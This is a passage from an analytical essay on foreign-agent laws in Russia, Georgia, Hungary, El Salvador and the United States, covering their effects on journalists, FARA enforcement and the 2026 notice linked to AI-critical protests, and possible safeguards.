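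A 2022 rewrite of Russia's foreign-agent law removed the requirement of foreign funding, so the Justice Ministry can now list anyone it considers "under foreign influence in other forms". Meduza's *Russia’s Justice Ministry says 96% of new ‘foreign agents’ receive no foreign* (2026) reports that Deputy Minister Oleg Sviridenko said only 4% of those listed in 2025 received foreign funding. He was defending the wider test, since the old one would have missed the other 96%. But the public can't learn from the register who funds that 96% from abroad, because they have no foreign funders.

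The Russian Ministry of Justice's published reasons for listing foreign agents mostly concern speech and contacts. According to its *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026), a notice of new listings on 4 December, N. S. Budaeva spread false information about state policy, opposed the war in Ukraine, shared material from other foreign agents and lives abroad. The entry doesn't mention a payment. In August the ministry added Mediazona, a news site known for covering trials and prisons. IPI's *Agentura.ru and three journalists designated as ‘foreign agents’* (2026) gives broadly similar grounds for the February listing of Agentura.ru, which reports on the security services.

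At the end of 2025 Russia had 888 people and organisations on its active list of foreign agents. Russian Election Monitor's *Pressure on journalists and media in 2025* (2026), which summarises a report by the Mass Media Defence Centre, counts 221 journalists, 62 bloggers and 78 media outlets among them, together 41% of the list.

The Centre's figures also cover only this law, whereas the EEAS total included others that Russia uses against critics. Courts imposed 942 penalties for breaking foreign-agent rules in 2025, up from 719 in 2024, including 354 on journalists, bloggers and outlets. An individual can now be fined 30,000 to 50,000 roubles (€330 to €550) for a missing label. Since autumn 2025, prosecutors have been able to open a criminal case after one such fine instead of two. They opened 54 of these cases during the year, 28 of them against journalists and media workers. The EU's asylum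 agency, EUAA, reports that at least 16 journalists faced such cases in 2024.

### What a listing does to a newsroom

The foreign-agent label itself harms independent media. Reuters' *Russia declares top journalist and video blogger 'foreign agents'* (2022) notes the label's Soviet-era connotations and the disclaimer that listed people must put before anything they publish. When Russia's justice ministry listed Meduza, a Russian news site run from Latvia, in April 2021, most of its advertisers left within days, and it survived by asking readers for money. VTimes, a business news site, closed within about a month of being listed. Companies could still legally advertise with both outlets at the time, as Russia did not ban advertising with foreign agents until 2024.

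Other income has become harder to collect. Since March 2025, designated people have had to receive royalties and some other Russian earnings in special bank accounts, which they can use only after the ministry lifts the designation. The donation platform Boosty blocked at least 26 accounts of listed journalists and activists that year. Gorby, a magazine that the ministry listed in June 2025, announced its closure.

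A listing can also affect people who merely work with an outlet. In September 2026 the ministry listed the newspaper Novaya Gazeta. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian authorities add Novaya Gazeta to ‘foreign agents’ registry* (2026) reports that officials named more than 100 people as "participants" in the newspaper's work. Participants must label posts connected with the newspaper and can be liable for its violations. In practice, courts can also penalise them for leaving the label off unrelated posts. Russian Election Monitor reports that the ministry gives no evidence that participants work for the outlet, and that the law provides no way to get off the list.

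Russia has put legal pressure on some of the journalists who expose covert operations. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports that a court sentenced Alesya Marokhovskaya, editor of the investigative site iStories, in absentia to ten months of correctional labour for not filing reports as a foreign agent. In October 2025 Russia also declared CORRECTIV, which helped expose the Doppelgänger and CopyCop operations, an "undesirable organisation". Under the law on undesirable organisations, which is separate from the foreign-agent law, taking part in a banned outlet's work can bring up to six years in prison, and donating to it is a crime.

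Cases are becoming harder to count because Russia has acted against the groups that track them. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) used data from the Russian rights group OVD-Info to calculate that the number of media organisations and workers labelled foreign agents or undesirable had tripled since February 2022. Russia banned RSF as undesirable in August 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that officials added OVD-Info to the list of extremists in June 2026, which exposes anyone who works for it to a long prison sentence.

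The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against the Russian law twice. In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), brought by 73 non-profit organisations, it found that the law violated freedom of association. The judges objected that the authorities could treat foreign money as foreign control without showing that anyone abroad directed the organisation. *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024) concerned 107 applicants, including journalists and media outlets. The Court concluded that the expanded law served to punish and intimidate, and did not meet any real need for transparency. Neither judgment has helped the applicants inside Russia, which the Council of Europe had expelled in March 2022. But the Court's reasoning matters to every country still in the Council, including Georgia.

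### Georgia, Hungary and two more recent laws

Georgia's first foreign-agent law, passed in 2024, required non-profit groups and media outlets that received more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as organisations "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". The fine for refusing was 25,000 lari, about $9,000. Most prominent independent outlets refused, and more than 100 organisations and outlets challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights.

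In April 2025 the Georgian parliament passed a second foreign-agent law, which the government presented as a word-for-word copy of FARA. It uses the American wording about orders, requests and direction, and a wilful violation carries up to five years in prison. Other laws passed that month probably affected newsrooms sooner. One required foreign donors to get government approval before giving a grant, and another barred broadcasters from taking most kinds of foreign funding. Under these rules, an outlet that depends on European grants can lose its income without anyone having to prove that it is a foreign agent.

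The effect of any one of these laws is hard to isolate. Mtavari Arkhi, a television channel critical of the government, went off the air in May 2025, but it also had debts and a dispute among its owners. In August a court sentenced Mzia Amaglobeli, who founded the news sites Batumelebi and Netgazeti, to two years in prison for slapping a police chief. Georgia fell from 77th in RSF's press freedom ranking in 2023 to 114th in 2025, a decline that reflects violence against reporters as well as legislation.

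A 2017 Hungarian law required associations and foundations that received at least 7.2 million forints (about €20,000) a year from foreign sources to register and describe themselves as "supported from abroad". The state also published the names of larger donors. In June 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings bind Hungary, found that the law restricted the free movement of capital and violated rights to privacy and association. The judges accepted that transparency about funding can be a legitimate aim, but not that every organisation above a fixed sum threatened the public interest. They also thought the label and the published names would deter donors.

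Hungary repealed its foreign-funding law in 2021, but a 2023 act created a Sovereignty Protection Office, which investigated the non-profit investigative news site Átlátszó in 2024. A bill of May 2025 would have let the government list foreign-supported organisations as threats to sovereignty and fine them up to 25 times the money they had received. It covered companies as well as charities, so it could have applied to commercial news outlets. The governing party postponed the vote after protests, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost power in April 2026.

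El Salvador's law of May 2025 imposes a 30% tax on the foreign funds of registered foreign agents unless the authorities exempt them, so a newsroom with a $100,000 grant could lose $30,000 of it. Fines go up to $250,000. The country's journalists' association later moved its legal registration abroad. In Kyrgyzstan, a new law on "foreign representatives" that closely followed the Russian model led a funder, the Open Society Foundations, to close its national foundation in 2024 after three decades.

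### Foreign direction and foreign money

Foreign funding is easier to prove than foreign direction, but it is weak evidence of who chooses the stories. Four hypothetical publishers show how much depends on what triggers the law.

| Publisher | More than 20% foreign income | Acting at a foreign request | Obliged to follow foreign instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exile newspaper with half its budget from a foundation that leaves the editors alone | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
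| AI news site that a ministry orders through two agencies | Covered, if the money's origin is known | Covered, if someone can prove the chain | Covered, if someone can prove the obligation |
| Unpaid blogger who posts a video because an embassy's press officer suggested it | Not covered | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| Columnist who agrees with a foreign government unprompted | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

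Russia's ministry could list all four. The British definition of direction corresponds to the last column and FARA to the middle one, which is why the word "request" matters. Barry quotes the legal scholar Nick Robinson's example of a friend in France who asks for your views on American trade policy. Answering arguably requires you to register. In one advisory opinion, the FARA Unit found an agency relationship because the parties had acted in "coordination", a word that does not appear in the Act.

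FARA also covers people who act at the request of someone whose activities a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part". Suppose a Dutch foundation pays most of the costs of an American non-profit newsroom, and the editor asks a reporter for a series on US farm subsidies. Read literally, the reporter is acting at the request of a newsroom that a foreign principal largely finances, even if the foundation doesn't know about the series. To be covered, the reporter must also be working "for or in the interests of" the foundation, but the Act doesn't define that phrase either.

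The Justice Department's advice has not settled when organisations must register as foreign agents. In October 2024 it advised an American non-profit to register over a conference it planned to hold with a foreign non-profit, although no foreign government was involved, according to the law firm Venable. In June 2025 the Department advised another organisation, which had a foreign principal, that it could rely on an exemption because its work concerned harms in the United States. Both opinions were among 17 that lawyers found on the Department's website, and the Department had removed them by November 2025.

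Public officials often treat foreign money as suspicious in itself. A February 2026 letter to the Justice Department, published by the Nebraska Attorney General's Office, calls for FARA investigations of 37 organisations into which a foreign charity had "funneled millions of dollars". A grant on that scale is a reason to ask what the donor got for it, but it doesn't make the recipient an agent unless the donor asked for something.

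### The 2025 memorandum and the September 2026 notice

President Trump's memorandum of 25 September 2025, known as NSPM-7, made FARA part of a campaign against political violence. It tells the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate non-governmental organisations, and Americans with "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks", that violate FARA by supporting groups that encourage domestic terrorism. The memorandum does not change FARA, and a prosecutor would still have to prove an agency relationship. But the law firm Mayer Brown warns non-profits and think tanks that their foreign ties, including funding, could be enough to start an investigation.

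Feuer, Berzon and Londoño (2026) report that in January 2026, during protests in Minneapolis against immigration agents, Aakash Singh, a senior Justice Department official, told federal prosecutors that the memorandum was the basis for prosecuting demonstrators. The episode did not concern FARA, but it shows that the Department was applying the memorandum to protest as well as to organised violence.

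On 16 September 2026 the Department of Justice published a notice about unregistered foreign agents. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* reproduces a passage that requires disclosure from a person who acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government". The Department says the law helps stop foreign governments from using hidden agents and covert funding "to illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings". It also acknowledges First Amendment protections and warns that both citizens and foreigners can be prosecuted.

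Critics read the notice as a threat to protesters. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, quotes its reference to furthering "the propaganda or other goals" of a foreign power and concludes that anyone who does so in public must notify the government. His paraphrase omits the condition that the person be an agent. Under that condition, sharing a goal with Beijing is lawful and does not require notifying the government. Still, "other goals" is very broad, and a protester without a lawyer could easily read the notice as Klippenstein does.

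The connection with AI rests on timing. Two days before the notice, Trump wrote on social media of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it. Klippenstein concedes that the notice doesn't identify particular protests. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) republishes a statement by the People's Forum, a left-wing organisation in New York that thinks the targets are opponents of the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The two critics name different targets and both readings are inferences, but a notice this open to interpretation can discourage several movements at once.

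There is also a real security concern. In June 2026 Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Department to investigate what he described as a network led by the Chinese Communist Party to turn Americans against data centres. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing American non-profits, some of which publish news and video. If Beijing secretly directs such outlets, this is the kind of operation Congress wrote FARA to expose, and the public should know about it whatever the merits of data centres.

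The funding link is better established than the link to Beijing. In an earlier letter, summarised in ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, Cotton put Singham's share of the activist group Code Pink's funding at about a quarter. Cotton relied on published reports for the claim that the Chinese government is the "ultimate paymaster". *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) cites a source who said that a grand jury was examining Singham. A grand jury is a good way to settle the question because it can compel bank records and testimony in private. Prosecutors might not need to prove Beijing's role, however. FARA can treat an American who lives abroad as a foreign principal, so evidence that an outlet published material at Singham's request could be enough.

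Congress has acted more publicly. In February 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee asked BreakThrough News, an outlet it connects with Singham, for records of its income and foreign contacts. The committee argued in part that the outlet's content "aligns with" the Chinese Communist Party's rhetoric. This is weak evidence, because an independent sympathiser would publish much the same things as a paid agent. According to The People's Forum, House Republicans later subpoenaed it, BreakThrough News and the research institute Tricontinental for internal communications. A newsroom's internal communications may include the names of sources.

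Other parts of the AI debate have also drawn FARA complaints. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law lists a letter from Senator Ted Cruz about the Centre for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, a British research group. Cruz cited the group's part in a San Francisco conference on AI safety and its comments to the US government on AI policy. Democrats have also asked for FARA investigations, for example into Al Jazeera's AJ+ channel.

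### Is FARA different in kind from the Russian law?

Defenders of FARA can point to large differences between it and Russia's law. FARA requires some relationship of agency, while Russia's ministry can list people for what they say. Registrants in the United States may still sell advertising, collect royalties and give lectures, but Russia bans its foreign agents from advertising and lecturing and freezes their royalties. American registrants are mostly lobbyists and public relations firms, whereas journalists, bloggers and outlets make up two-fifths of the Russian list. Russian prosecutors opened four times as many foreign-agent cases against journalists in 2025 as American prosecutors brought in total under FARA between 1966 and 2015.

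American and Russian courts also differ. In 1951 the Justice Department prosecuted the civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois and his colleagues at the Peace Information Center for circulating a petition against nuclear weapons without registering as foreign agents. The judge threw the case out because prosecutors could not show a real connection with a foreign principal. A Russian journalist making similar arguments in a Moscow court is much less likely to win.

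Most of these protections, however, lie outside the Act's text. Georgia adopted nearly the same wording without the decades of restrained enforcement or the independent courts. It did so within a year of passing a funding-based law that many of the same organisations had refused to obey. In the United States, restraint depends partly on who holds office. Reason's *Does Reporting Bad News About the Iran War Make You a Foreign* (2026) describes how an official White House account suggested that Tim Miller, a journalist at The Bulwark, should register because he had shared a summary of an Iranian television report. Nobody abroad had asked him to share it, so he had no duty to register. A freelancer without a publisher's lawyers might have deleted the post anyway.

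FARA currently differs in kind from foreign-agent laws elsewhere, but mainly because the legal systems differ. Narrower wording would make that difference depend less on the good behaviour of whoever enforces the law. It would also make FARA less useful as a model for governments that want to copy its broad wording without the legal system around it.

### Exposed addresses and frightened donors

Disclosure rules can hurt journalists even when officials apply them in good faith, because anyone can read a public register. The clearest case is FARA, which requires registrants to give their home addresses. An Iranian or Russian exile who registers reveals their address to the government that drove them out. CPJ records that in July 2025 somebody threw a rock marked "foreign agent" through the windows of the St Petersburg flat of Vadim Vaganov, a journalist who had already left the country. CPJ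 doesn't report how the attacker knew the address, but the incident shows how people labelled foreign agents can be targeted when their addresses are known.

Journalists' relatives are also at risk. Police searched the home of Marokhovskaya's parents in Magadan, in Russia's far east, and the home of relatives of Aleksandra Garmazhapova, another investigative journalist, in St Petersburg.

Publishing donors' names may do more damage than publishing owners' names, since an owner chose to be responsible for the outlet and a donor may have sent only ten euros. For a Russian who donates to Meduza, which Russia has banned as "undesirable", an entry in a foreign register would be evidence of a crime. Foundations with staff or grantees in a repressive country face a similar risk.

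The U.S. Supreme Court has taken seriously the fear that disclosure can expose people to retaliation. In 1958 it stopped Alabama from demanding the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, whose members had faced threats and lost jobs. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) it struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. California had said it would keep the names private but had mistakenly put nearly 2,000 of the forms online.

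### Safeguards and the evasions they allow

An exemption for news media is the most obvious protection. FARA exempts American news organisations only if foreigners neither direct nor finance them, so an exile newsroom funded by a European grant does not qualify. A wider exemption would cover that newsroom, but CopyCop, whose sites already pose as newspapers, could try to use it too. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to outlets that name a responsible editor and disclose their owners. That would exclude most throwaway sites, though Tenet Media, which had real presenters and founders, might have qualified.

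Control tests protect newsrooms that accept foreign money but don't take instructions from the sponsor. Sponsors can get around these tests by funding people who already agree with them, or people who will try to please them in the hope of another grant. Regulators could look for practical signs of control, such as a sponsor who approves articles before publication, pays by the article or has a login to the publishing system. RT's alleged access to Tenet's internal systems would have counted as a sign of control, but an unconditional annual grant of any size would not.

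Funding thresholds exempt outlets with small grants, but percentages and fixed sums have different flaws. Under Georgia's 20% rule, a local site with an income of $50,000 had to register if it took $11,000 from abroad, while a broadcaster with an income of $50 million could take $9 million without registering. A fixed sum avoids this problem, but AI content is so cheap to produce that funding is a poor guide to an operation's scale. A $50,000 threshold would have exempted Dougan, whose budget of about $3,000 a month comes to $36,000 a year, but covered a newspaper whose foreign grant pays one reporter's salary.

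Confidential filing would let a regulator see names that the public can't. It suits home addresses, since legal papers can be served at a lawyer's office. If it also covered sponsors, a state could hide its role by claiming that its contractors feared harassment, which is one reason the Hanover Institute gives for not naming its writers. A better rule would publish the names of any government or state-funded body that pays and keep private individuals confidential. Even that requires a government that can be trusted with the file, and in Russia the police would treat a confidential list of donors as a list of suspects.

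Court review before a listing takes effect would help most in countries where ministries now list people first and leave them to appeal. But a sponsor with good lawyers could prolong a case until after an election, and many Storm-1516 sites have served their purpose within days. A 2018 French law requires judges to rule within 48 hours on requests to stop the mass spread of false claims before a national election. A judge can't examine a chain of shell companies in two days, though, so a quick hearing would suit a temporary label better than a final finding. Court review would do little good in Georgia or Russia, where the courts rarely block the government.

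Neutral labels remove some of the stigma, but polite wording is not enough. Hungary's "supported from abroad" sounds harmless and still failed in court. A label that gives the payer and the amount informs readers without suggesting disloyalty, and it distinguishes a Dutch foundation from a Russian ministry. However, an operator could comply by giving a name that means nothing to readers, as Hanover's footer does by starting with two companies. The planned American rule on digital labels will prevent this only if it requires the agent to plainly name the government at the end of the chain.

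The last safeguard is to begin with a warning and a deadline, then impose fines, and reserve prison for people who deliberately conceal work for a state. Russia has moved the other way by allowing prosecution after a single fine. FARA has no civil fines. Canada's scale of fines is closer to what a small newsroom needs if it has misunderstood the form. A ministry would pay the same fines for its contractor as a cost of doing business, and they would do little to deter an anonymous operator in another country. The lobbyists who registered after Manafort's indictment did so because they feared prosecution. If lawmakers removed criminal penalties to protect newsrooms, the sponsors' American contractors would no longer have that reason to register.
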